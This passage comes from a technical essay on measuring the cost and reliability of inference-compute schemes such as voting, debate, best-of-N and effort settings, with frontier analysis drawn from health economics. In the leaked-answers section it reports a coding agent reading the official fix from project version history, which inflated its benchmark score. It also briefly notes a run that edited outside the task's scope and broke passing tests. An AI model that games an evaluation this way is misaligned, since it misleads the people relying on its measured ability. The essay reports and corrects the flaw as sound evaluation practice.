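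Leaderboards have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks aren't significant after correction.

Trying many versions of one scheme and reporting the best is a less visible form of multiple testing. Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts on 1,000 questions, each prompt has a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. The best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average, and the extra two points will disappear on new questions. Choosing the number of rounds, the prompts and the other settings on one set of questions and testing the choice on another solves this problem. The baseline needs the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favor the scheme that was tried in more versions.

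Yang and colleagues excluded every task that a model had seen during development and fixed their 350 test tasks before running any scheme on them. Mirzaei instead set one configuration per scheme in advance and never tuned it. Mirzaei's approach prevents inflated scores, but it may understate the performance of a scheme that needs tuning to work well.

### Rare failures

The sample sizes above suit schemes that fail on a tenth or a third of tasks. They are far too small for schemes that rarely fail. Suppose one scheme fails on 1 task in 1,000 and another on 1 in 2,000, and a buyer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With separate tasks for each scheme, the number of trials per scheme is:

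n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, n is about 47,000, because it takes that many trials of each scheme to collect roughly 47 failures from one and 24 from the other. At 6 cents a run, comparing one run with ten votes costs about $31,000. Pairing reduces the number of tasks to about 16,000 at best, when the better scheme never fails where the other succeeds.

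A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The data can't rule out any rate lower than that at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. The trials also have to resemble the tasks the scheme will handle in use. If the scheme always fails on a kind of document the test set leaves out, more trials from the same set won't reveal it.

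### Faults that change the result

All of these calculations can mislead if the experiment handicaps one scheme. Several recent papers report such faults in their own first results, in enough detail to show how large the distortion was.

Limits on text length are a common cause. A model can handle only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and the server's operator may set a lower limit. Ferreira and colleagues ran debates on 23 open models, and for five models that reason at length, the transcript filled the window before the last round. These models then returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong. In debates between seven instances of Qwen3.5-27B, 93 to 100% of final answers were empty on three of the five sets of tasks. Across 276 paired comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points. Repeating the affected runs with a larger window reduced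 the deficit to 0.06 points.

The same team found a fault in the opposite direction on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their software identified reasoning models by name and allowed them 40,960 tokens, but it missed eight models and left them with 4,096. Single answers often broke off mid-derivation, whereas later rounds of a debate could build on another instance's answer. Debate led voting by 3.2 points with the fault in place, but trailed by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points when every model had the full budget.

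Mirzaei had a similar problem, but lost questions instead of answers. The verifier in best-of-N has to read eight solutions at once, and 151 of these requests failed because they exceeded the server's limit. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, so the remaining questions were easier than the ones lost. On one benchmark, a single chain of thought scored 67.9% on the 78 remaining questions and 47.3% on all 150. Dropping the failed requests would have tested best-of-N on easier questions than the other schemes, so Mirzaei reran them with a higher limit.

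The rule for scoring incomplete answers can reverse the result of a comparison. In one scheme that Yang and colleagues tested, a model chooses among three programs it wrote earlier, and sometimes it returns no usable choice. They had decided in advance to count this as a failure, and under that rule the scheme scored 8.6 points below a single attempt. If the software instead submits the first available program in those cases, the scheme scores 3.6 points above a single attempt at the same cost. The second figure is closer to what a sensible user would get, although the researchers calculated it after seeing the results. On a set of office-style tasks with apps, one model failed to complete a stage of the procedure in 159 of 160 attempts. A score from those attempts measures whether the model can follow the format and doesn't show whether comparing plans helps.

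Leaked answers can make extra compute look more useful than it is. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent has to fix a fault in a real software project. The project files included their version history, which often contained the official fix. The agent read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at the highest effort tested. The researchers then removed the history and restricted internet access.

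| Tasks solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| History removed, internet restricted | 59.1% | 59.1% |

At the highest effort, the agent solved eight tasks only with the original files and none only with the corrected ones (p = 0.008 on McNemar's test). The apparent 16-point gain from extra effort disappeared with the corrected files. With 44 tasks and one run per task, this doesn't prove that extra effort is worthless on such work, but a buyer relying on the original comparison would have paid for effort that made the agent better at finding the answer key.

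A scheme may also do well because part of it never runs. Reflexion lets the model decide whether to retry, and Mirzaei's smallest model judged itself right on all 300 questions, so the test measured single answers instead of reflection. Only the count of retries revealed this. The model scored 3.9 points above voting at equal cost on GSM8K, but 5.0 points below when Mirzaei forced it to reflect and retry. Neither difference is significant, but someone who saw only the first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reflection.

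Reflexion is also the standard example of a scheme that benefits from seeing the correct answers. In some experiments, the program stops retrying as soon as the model's answer matches the answer key. A model with a 50% chance of being right on each attempt would then reach 75% with one retry, even if it learned nothing from its mistake, and it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion beat voting by a large margin when it had the answer key, but did worse than voting when GPT-4 had to judge the answers itself.

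Such a stopping rule is fair only if the user will have the same check, such as a test suite, and the competing schemes may use it too. Sun and colleagues meet the second condition when they compare retrying at higher effort with retrying at the same effort, because both policies learn whether the first attempt failed.

Scoring programs can contain errors that no statistical test will catch. Mirzaei's first analysis scored best-of-N on the majority answer among the eight candidates instead of the answer the verifier chose. Best-of-N therefore seemed to match voting, when its real accuracy was up to 17 points lower. Mirzaei noticed the error only because two numbers that should have differed were identical to the decimal place. He then wrote a second program to recalculate every result from the stored text.

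### What a report of a comparison should state

A reader can judge a claim that one scheme beats another at equal cost if the report gives the following.

- The exact models, prompts, temperatures, effort settings and limits on output and context, for the scheme and the baseline alike.
- The average cost that each scheme actually incurred, with the unit, the treatment of input and cached tokens, and the calls that judge or combine answers.
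- The baseline's accuracy at that same cost, preferably as a curve over several budgets.
- The number of questions and of runs per question, and how the researchers chose the questions.
- The difference paired by question, with its interval, and the smallest difference that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.
- The number of comparisons the researchers made, including the ones they left out of the results, and the correction they applied.
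- Which data they used to choose the configuration, and how much tuning the baseline received.
- How many answers were empty, cut off or unreadable under each scheme, how the scoring treated them, and whether the verdict survives a different rule.
- How often each optional step ran, such as a retry, a revision or an early stop.
- What information each scheme had about correctness, and whether a user would have it too.
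- What the researchers did to look for leaked answers, especially where agents could search files or the internet.
- The raw outputs and the scoring program, so that someone else can recalculate the result.

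## Finding the frontier and the price of each failure avoided

Comparing two schemes at the same budget shows which is better at that budget. But buyers usually choose among many options at different costs, such as a model with five effort settings, each with one, three or ten votes. Health economists face the same problem when a clinic can offer only one of several screening programmes, and they have a standard procedure for it.

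### The procedure from health economics

The procedure compares each option with a cheaper neighbour. If option B costs more than option A but fails less often on the same tasks, then:

marginal cost per failure avoided = (cost of B − cost of A) ÷ (failures of A − failures of B)

Health economists call this the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, and they can use any unit of benefit in the denominator. In *Cost-effectiveness of different strategies for diagnosis of uncomplicated urinary tract infections*, the unit is one more correctly classified patient, which is similar to one more correct verdict from an overseer.

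1. Put the options in order of cost.
2. Strike out every option that costs more than another and does no better. These options are "dominated".
3. Compute the ratio between each remaining option and its cheaper neighbour.
4. If an option's ratio is higher than the next option's, strike it out and recompute. Repeat until the ratios rise from each option to the next.

The remaining options form the frontier. The fourth step removes "extendedly dominated" options, which *An evaluation of liquid-based cytology and human papillomavirus testing* defines as those that no single option beats but a combination of two does. Here is an invented example with three schemes.

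| Scheme | Cost per task | Success | Failures per 1,000 tasks | Marginal cost per failure avoided, against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 cent | 64% | 360 | – |
| B | 5 cents | 65% | 350 | $4.00 |
| C | 10 cents | 70% | 300 | $1.00 |

No scheme here is dominated, because each one costs more than the last and does better. But the cost per failure avoided falls from $4 between A and B to $1 between B and C, so B fails the fourth step. A buyer could send four in nine tasks, chosen at random, to C and the rest to A. This mixture costs the same as B, 5 cents per task, and succeeds on 66.7% of tasks, compared with 65% for B. Once B is removed, moving from A to C costs an extra $90 per 1,000 tasks and avoids 60 failures, or $1.50 per failure avoided.

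Leaving B in the table could lead to a bad decision. Someone who loses $2 on every failure would see that the first step costs $4 per failure avoided and stay with A, even though going straight to C costs $1.50 per failure avoided and is worth it. Measuring every option against A instead would hide what the last step costs. *Optimization of Elderly Influenza and Pneumococcal Immunization Programs in Beijing, China* rejects comparing every option with a common reference for this kind of choice and computes the ratios in sequence. The buyer then moves up the frontier until the next ratio exceeds what avoiding a failure is worth. A later section discusses this limit.

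Mixing schemes only makes sense over many tasks, and it gives some customers better service than others. If the buyer cares about success in all k runs, each task should keep the same scheme from run to run, because switching at random makes the results less consistent.

A buyer combining two schemes can do at least as well as a random mixture of them, and may do better by choosing which tasks get the expensive one. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive model if its confidence is low. Two-model cascades drawn from a pool of eight models beat the best single model within the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark and the confidence score. Random mixing might achieve some of that gain, since a single model often leaves part of the budget unspent.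 Bouchard also proves that in the best cascade of several models, the expected gain in accuracy per unit of further cost is the same at every point where a question can pass to a more expensive model. If it were higher at one point than at another, moving some spending there would avoid more failures for the same money.

### Frontiers in agent evaluation

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, brought cost-accuracy frontiers into the evaluation of agents. They re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, five times each, alongside simple baselines. One baseline, which they called warming, retried up to five times when a program failed the example tests, raising the temperature each time. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best elaborate agent's. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more.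 They also applied the mixture rule, which removed the strategy of calling GPT-4 once from the frontier.

Much of the same team followed this with a public leaderboard, described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025). They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier, and the most expensive model was on it for only one benchmark. Those models are now old, but the study also shows how quickly a frontier can go out of date, since the price of OpenAI's o3 had already fallen by 80%. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when the researchers measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars.

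Cost-accuracy frontiers have since become common in papers on inference compute. For example, Wunderlich and colleagues draw one for 34 configurations (discussed in the section on debate and mixture-of-agents). Many of these plots omit the mixture rule, so readers may need to apply it themselves.

### Effort settings on hard coding tasks

Weinberger and Hozez (2026) report a real example small enough to work through by hand in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*. They chose 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose official fixes change at least two files and 40 lines. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted each task once at each of three effort levels (low, high and extra-high). The total costs below are the reported cost per solved task multiplied by the number of tasks solved.

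| Model and effort | Total cost | Tasks solved, of 25 | Cost per solved task | Place when a buyer can use either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low | $12.75 | 17 | $0.75 | On the frontier |
| Sonnet 5, low | $21.12 | 12 | $1.76 | Dominated |
| Opus 5, high | $34.02 | 18 | $1.89 | Beaten by a mixture |
| Sonnet 5, high | $44.08 | 19 | $2.32 | On the frontier |
| Sonnet 5, extra-high | $51.00 | 17 | $3.00 | Dominated |
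| Opus 5, extra-high | $57.92 | 16 | $3.62 | Dominated |

For Opus 5 alone, high effort costs $21.27 more than low effort and solves one more task. That extra task therefore costs far more than the $1.89 average at high effort. Extra-high effort is dominated because it costs the most and solves the fewest tasks. Of the runs that failed only at extra-high effort, one made an edit outside the task's scope and broke previously passing tests, and another ran out of time without producing a fix.

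A difference of one task is well within the noise. In an earlier round of the same study, Opus 5 at low effort solved 16 of these 25 tasks instead of 17, so repeating the same setting changed the count by as much as raising the effort did. The tasks on which the Opus settings differed also did not show the same difference in a second run, so the improvement priced at $21 may not exist.

The evidence for Sonnet 5 is stronger. High effort solved every task that low effort solved, plus seven that it missed (p = 0.016 on McNemar's test), at about $3.28 per extra task. But this was a secondary comparison. The main comparison, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was between extra-high and low effort. Extra-high effort gained six tasks and lost one, a difference that was not significant.

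The price of $3.28 also applies only to someone who has to use Sonnet. A buyer with access to both models would start from Opus at low effort, which solves five more tasks than Sonnet at low effort for less money. Moving from there to Opus at high effort costs $21.27 for one more task, and moving on to Sonnet at high effort costs $10.06 for another. Because the second step costs less per extra task than the first, Opus at high effort is not on the frontier, and the buyer should compare Opus at low effort directly with Sonnet at high effort, at $15.67 per extra task. That step gains only two tasks, which is within the noise, so Opus at low effort is the best-supported choice.

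Other parts of the study produced clearer examples of dominated options. On eight easier tasks, both models solved everything at low effort. Maximum effort raised the cost per success by 1.5 to 2.8 times and produced one fewer success. In another experiment, six open models were told to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best. They used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens, and across all runs with such an instruction, the success rate was 95.2%, against 96.5% without one.

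### Cost per success

Weinberger and Hozez recommend cost per successful task as the final measure of an agent's efficiency. Erol, El and colleagues had developed this measure more formally in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). The cost-of-pass of a model on a question is C ÷ R, where C is the expected cost of one run and R is the chance that the run is right. If runs are independent, a right answer takes 1/R runs on average. If each run costs 2 cents and has a one-in-four chance of being right, the cost-of-pass is 8 cents.

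Erol and colleagues compare this with the price of a human expert, whom they assume to be always right. For a science question from GPQA Diamond, 35 minutes of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs about $58. They take the cheaper of the model and the expert for each question, then average over the questions, so a question that the model never solves costs the expert's price. On the 2024 AIME, a run of Llama-3.1-8B cost 0.02 cents, but the average with an expert as backup was $15.33. With o3-mini, whose runs cost about 2 cents, the average was $2.03. Using Indian wages for the experts shifted the results slightly towards the cheapest models, because failures cost less.

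The researchers tested ten models on six sets of questions, with eight runs per question. Small models were the most economical for simple arithmetic, large models did well on questions that require knowledge, and reasoning models were best for hard mathematics. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost-of-pass halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the AIME. The researchers also gave the non-reasoning models extra compute. Self-refinement lowered the cost-of-pass by 24.9% on GPQA Diamond and 6.7% on BBQ, a test of social bias, but not on the other four sets. Voting with three or four samples did not lower it on any of the six.

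The result for voting follows from the definition of cost-of-pass, so it is not evidence against voting. A vote among k runs can return the right answer only if at least one run is right, and the chance of that is at most k × R. The vote costs k × C, so its cost-of-pass can't be lower than C ÷ R, the cost-of-pass of a single run. Cost-of-pass is the expected cost for a user who can recognise a right answer for free and retries until one appears. Such a user doesn't need to vote. Erol and colleagues accept that including the cost of checking, or a severe penalty for errors, could favour using more inference compute.

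They also found that random guessing can produce a misleadingly low cost-of-pass. When they had Llama-3.1-8B pick options at random on GPQA Diamond, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real model with an expert as backup. Random answers are useless to anyone who can't already tell which ones are right.

Like the averages discussed earlier, cost-of-pass can't show whether the next unit of compute is worth buying, even without guessing. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports the cost-of-pass of four agent configurations on 300 coding tasks. The cheapest solved 65.67% at 10 cents per task, for a cost-of-pass of 16 cents. The most successful solved 76.67% at 52 cents per task, for a cost-of-pass of 68 cents, more than four times as high. But it solves 11 more tasks in every hundred for about 42 cents more per task,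 which is about $3.80 per extra task solved. If each unsolved task takes a programmer an hour, the most successful configuration is a much better buy despite its higher cost-of-pass.

Cost per success falls as long as each additional success costs less than the average so far, and it is lowest where the two are equal. That point does not depend on what a success is worth. *Interpreting cost-effectiveness ratios in a cost-effectiveness analysis of risk-tailored prostate screening* criticises a medical study for relying on such an average, because including the men at highest risk kept the average favourable and obscured the poorer return from screening the rest.

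Cost per success is useful when success rates are equal, because it ranks options by cost alone. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) compares leading agents whose pass rates on Terminal-Bench are statistically tied. Among the four with list prices, the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. When success rates differ, cost per success needs context. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recommends publishing it with the success rate, the cost of a failure and the token budget.

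### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Papers on inference compute often plot reliability against the logarithm of cost, so each equal step along the axis multiplies the cost by the same factor. If the plot is a rising straight line, the price of each further failure avoided rises steeply, even though the line can look like a constant return. The invented figures below assume that reliability rises 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in cost.

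| Cost per 1,000 tasks | Success | Failures | Marginal cost per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60% | 400 | – |
| $100 | 70% | 300 | $0.90 |
| $1,000 | 80% | 200 | $9 |
| $10,000 | 90% | 100 | $90 |

If each tenfold increase in spending gains g points, each further point costs 10^(1/g) times as much as the one before. That is 26% more when g is 10, 58% more when g is 5, and more than three times as much when g is 2. If the vertical axis instead shows failures and is also logarithmic, a straight line means that each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. If that fraction is half, the marginal cost per failure avoided grows twentyfold with each step, because each step adds ten times as much spending as the last and avoids half as many failures.

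Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a plot of this kind for current models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*. They gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 long command-line tasks, and estimated the costs from token use and list prices, without discounts for cached text. Tencent's hy4 passed 15 tasks for $285, Kimi K3 passed 17 for $2,471, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 for $5,205 and GPT-6 Astra passed 37 for $30,581. Their frontier includes all four models, but a mixture of hy4 and GPT-5.6 Sol would pass between 22 and 23 tasks at Kimi K3's cost, so Kimi K3 is no longer on the frontier if mixtures are allowed.

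Moving from hy4 to GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $290 for each extra task passed. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra costs about $5,075 for each, over 17 times as much. The increase looks much smaller on the logarithmic plot, where the second segment is about half as steep as the first, and in GPT-6 Astra's average cost of about $830 per passed task. GPT-6 Astra's lead of five tasks over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from one kind of work, in which an agent reconstructs a program from examples of its behaviour. On the other 47 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 14 and GPT-6 Astra 13, so a buyer whose work resembles only those tasks would have no reason to pay more.

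A logarithmic cost axis also makes extended dominance hard to spot by eye. Mixtures of two options lie on a straight line between them when the axis is linear, but on a curve below that line when it is logarithmic. At Kimi K3's cost, a straight line drawn between hy4 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the logarithmic plot is at about 28 tasks, five more than the mixture can deliver. A model that passed 25 tasks at that cost would look dominated but would belong on the frontier.

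Li and colleagues also show that marginal cost rises within a run. Because the agents reread a longer history at every step, the third hour accounted for 51% of all spending but only 21% of the passes. A pass cost $708 in the third hour, compared with $90 in the first. Discounts for cached text would narrow this gap.

### Uncertainty in the ratio

The marginal cost per failure avoided divides one uncertain difference by another. When both relative errors are small and independent, the relative standard error of the ratio is approximately:

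√((relative error of the cost difference)² + (relative error of the success difference)²)

For Sonnet 5, the paired formula used earlier for comparing schemes gives the gain of seven tasks a standard error of √(7 − 7²/25), or 2.2 tasks, which is 32% of the gain. If the extra cost were uncertain by 10%, the ratio of cost to gain would be uncertain by 34%, with nearly all of that uncertainty coming from the success counts. Testing more tasks would therefore reduce the uncertainty, while measuring the cost more precisely would hardly help.

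An error of 32% is too large for the approximation to give a reliable interval. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 2.6 to 11.4 tasks. Dividing the extra $22.96 by each end gives a price between $2 and $8.80 per extra task, which is far from symmetric around $3.28. Even this range is rough, because 25 tasks is a small sample for the formula.

The calculation gives no reliable price for Opus 5. High effort solved one more task than low effort, but the interval for that gain includes zero even if the two settings differed on only that task. The price per failure avoided could therefore be anything from about $7 upwards, and high effort may even solve fewer tasks than low effort. A negative ratio is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that an option costs less and solves more or that it costs more and solves less.

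Resampling whole tasks, as in the bootstrap described earlier, accounts for both sources of uncertainty together. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) used this method for its intervals on success and dollar cost across 40 tasks. A buyer can recalculate the frontier in each resample and count how often each option appears on it. Hard tasks tend to cost more and fail more often, and this method preserves that link because it keeps each task's cost and result together.

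A buyer can avoid dividing by a number near zero by choosing a dollar value for each solved task, multiplying it by the number of extra tasks solved, and subtracting the extra cost. Health economists call the result the net monetary benefit. If a solved task is worth $10, moving Sonnet 5 from low to high effort on these 25 tasks gains about $47, with an interval from $3 to $91 when the costs are treated as exact. At $5 per solved task, the gain is $12, with an interval from a loss of $10 to a gain of $34, so 25 tasks are too few to settle whether high effort is worth its cost.

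## Sampling several answers and voting

Voting is the easiest scheme to evaluate in advance, because a short calculation gives its expected reliability. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and each run has the same chance p of being right, independently of the others. A vote among three runs succeeds if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.7 these come to 0.343 and 0.441, or 78.4% together. For a larger odd number of runs, the calculation adds the probabilities of all outcomes in which more than half are right. The last column of the table assumes 6 cents a run.

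| Votes | Success | Failures per 1,000 questions | Marginal cost per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 300 | – |
| 3 | 78.4% | 216 | $1.43 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 163 | $2.27 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 99 | $3.73 |

When p is above one half, avoiding each further failure takes more compute, but the increase is slow, and with enough votes the majority is almost always right. This is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. At p = 0.3, taking the majority of nine votes lowers the success rate from 30% to 10%.

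A large panel will usually be divided even when its majority is almost always right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that the majority of 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two advisers take each side on about 61% of questions.

### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

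Taking a fixed number of votes wastes runs on questions that the first few votes have settled. If the plan is nine votes and the first five agree, the other four can't change the result. Drawing answers one at a time and stopping when one of them leads by k votes uses fewer runs.

To find the chance of error, take any sequence of draws that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong in every draw gives a sequence of the same length that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and this second sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as probable as the first. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so:

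odds of error = ((1 − p)/p)^k

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule and gives the expected number of draws as k(2P − 1)/(2p − 1), where P is the chance that the rule returns the right answer. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds of error are (1/9)³, or 1 to 729, so the rule is right 99.86% of the time. It takes 3 × 0.997 ÷ 0.8, or about 3.7 draws on average. The average is close to three because the first three answers agree on 73% of questions. Voting with a fixed number of draws would be right 99.73% of the time with seven draws and 99.91% with nine, so the rule needs about half as many draws for similar reliability.

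The formula also shows that the strength of a vote depends on its margin, not on the number of voters. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, each of 14 advisers is right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits 8 to 6. Two advisers who agree are also right 84.5% of the time, so an 8–6 vote deserves no more trust than a 2–0 vote, even though more advisers took part.

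### Why real curves flatten

On GSM8K, Mirzaei's small model answered 70.1% of questions correctly in a single run and would have reached 79.2% with eight or nine votes, far short of the 90% in the table. The main reason is that p differs from question to question. The next table compares two invented models that both score 78% in a single run on two-option questions.

| Votes | A chance of 0.78 on every question | 0.9 on 80% of questions, 0.3 on the other 20% |
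|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 87.6% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 92.6% | 82.6% |
| 9 | 97.1% | 81.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

For the second model, voting raises accuracy on the easy questions and lowers it on the hard ones. Five votes already get 99.1% of the easy questions right, so further votes can add almost nothing there, while accuracy on the hard questions keeps falling, from 30% with one vote to 16% with five and 10% with nine. At 6 cents a run, going from three votes to five costs about $24 per failure avoided. For every 1,000 questions, going from five to nine costs another $240 and adds about seven failures.

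The lead-by-k rule has the same problem. With k = 3, the second model gets 81.3% of questions right and uses 4.3 draws on average, which is worse than a plain vote among three. The rule also does the most harm on hard questions, where it averages 6.4 draws, against 3.7 on easy ones, and returns the wrong answer 93% of the time.

As the number of votes grows, the winning answer to each question becomes the one the model gives most often. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which that answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling.

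With more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common without winning a majority. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time on a question. If all its errors fall on one wrong answer, three votes give the right answer 35% of the time, and accuracy approaches 0% as more votes are added. If the errors are spread evenly over three wrong answers, at 20% each, three votes give the right answer 45% of the time (with ties broken at random), and accuracy approaches 100%. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that the spread of errors affects accuracy both with a few votes and in the limit. In one set of runs in *When More Sampling Hurts*, the right answer was the most common on 45% of problems but had an absolute majority on only 20%. A system that accepts an answer only when more than half the runs agree would lose over half the correct answers that voting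 could give on those problems.

Voting can also raise average accuracy while lowering the chance of success on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised the Qwen model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the Llama model's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of success on 56.6% of the problems for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, as the theory predicts for models that are usually wrong. The average is a suitable guide for someone concerned with the total number of failures, but someone who needs an answer to one particular hard problem should expect voting to make success slightly less likely.

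### How fast a vote settles

Feng, Alonso and Odonnat (2025), in *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, work out how quickly voting approaches its limit. If a model gives its commonest answer with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the chance that x votes return something other than the commonest answer is, for large x, at most about:

exp(−x(√p₁ − √p₂)²)

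When the most common answer has probability 0.9 and the second most common has probability 0.1, two more votes are enough to halve this bound. When the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, halving it takes about 124 more votes.

The error on a single question therefore falls exponentially, but the average over many questions falls much more slowly, because after a while only questions whose top two answers are nearly tied remain unsettled. For a broad class of question sets, Feng and colleagues derive a power law in which the part of the average error that voting can remove falls as 1/√x, where x is the number of votes. Quadrupling the votes halves that part, but avoiding one more failure then takes eight times as many extra votes as before.

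They checked this with three open models by storing 100 answers to each question and simulating votes from them. When Llama-3.2-3B answered the free-response questions of GSM8K, the error followed a power law down to its limit. When Qwen2.5-32B answered the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, accuracy often rose and then fell, as it does in the table above. They attribute the difference to wrong answers being spread over many values in free-response questions but concentrated on a few options in multiple-choice ones. These models are small by current standards, so the slopes won't carry over to newer ones, but the reasoning doesn't depend on model size.

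### Right answers that lose the vote

The right answer is often among the samples even when it isn't chosen. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems. They tried three ways of choosing a final answer: plain voting, taking the answer rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and voting with each answer weighted by its reward-model score. The table shows results for whichever method gained most from the extra samples.

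| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Problems on which the method chose a right answer | 40.50% | 41.41% |

Using a hundred times as much compute raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which is about one more problem solved out of 128. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same model's correct solutions to GSM8K problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, including most of those for problems that the model rarely solved. This suggests that most of the rare right answers were not lucky guesses, so a good enough verifier could pick them out. For software tasks, test suites can serve as the verifier. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of tasks in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250. Five attempts with this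 model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the tasks, whereas one attempt with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24%. But this comparison assumes that the user has the benchmark's own tests, and even those gave inconsistent results on 11.3% of the tasks.

The gap persisted in a 2026 competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports 21 entries that used gpt-oss-120b, an open model, with eight votes per problem. They solved 39.3 problems on average. The organisers' analysis indicates that the same model solves about 45.5 at least once in 20 attempts. Some of the difference arises because 20 attempts give the model more chances than eight, and the rest comes from correct answers that lost the vote.

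Nitarach also gave the eight attempts different instructions, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, hoping they would make different mistakes. Three such mixtures scored 40, 40 and 38. Scores for the unmixed version had a standard deviation of 1.7, so one entry per mixture can't show a gain or a loss. The choice of model mattered far more, since a smaller model with the same eight votes averaged 31. Raising the smaller model's votes from eight to 32 within the same five-hour limit lowered its score to 26, because each attempt had less time.

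The paper claims that mixed instructions failed because errors were already uncorrelated, and supports this with negative estimates of the correlation between attempts. Those estimates are an artefact of the paper's formula, which always returns −1/(N − 1) for a problem on which some of the N attempts succeed and some fail.

### Errors that one model repeats

Runs of one model on one question are independent draws, yet over a set of questions their errors are correlated, because the runs tend to fail on the same questions. The correlation is the variance of p across questions, divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. For the second model in the earlier table, that is 0.0576 ÷ 0.1716, or 0.34. Researchers often turn such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of votes:

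effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, which here is about three. *Odds Law* (2026) derives this formula and also proves that the error of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which each voter is right less than half the time. The second result sets the limit on accuracy. The effective number describes only how much the vote share varies, and using it to predict accuracy gives too high a figure here. A majority of three independent votes, each with a 78% chance of being right, would be right 87.6% of the time, which the second model cannot reach with any number of votes.

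*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat the same error when sampled again. For each wrong answer a model gave at temperature 0, the study drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and classed the error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors occurred about as often or slightly more often. Agreement between samples also didn't help detect self-consistent errors. On the science questions, a standard method that measures how much the samples differ scored 0.88 at separating Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from its inconsistent errors, but 0.46 at separating them from its self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is chance.

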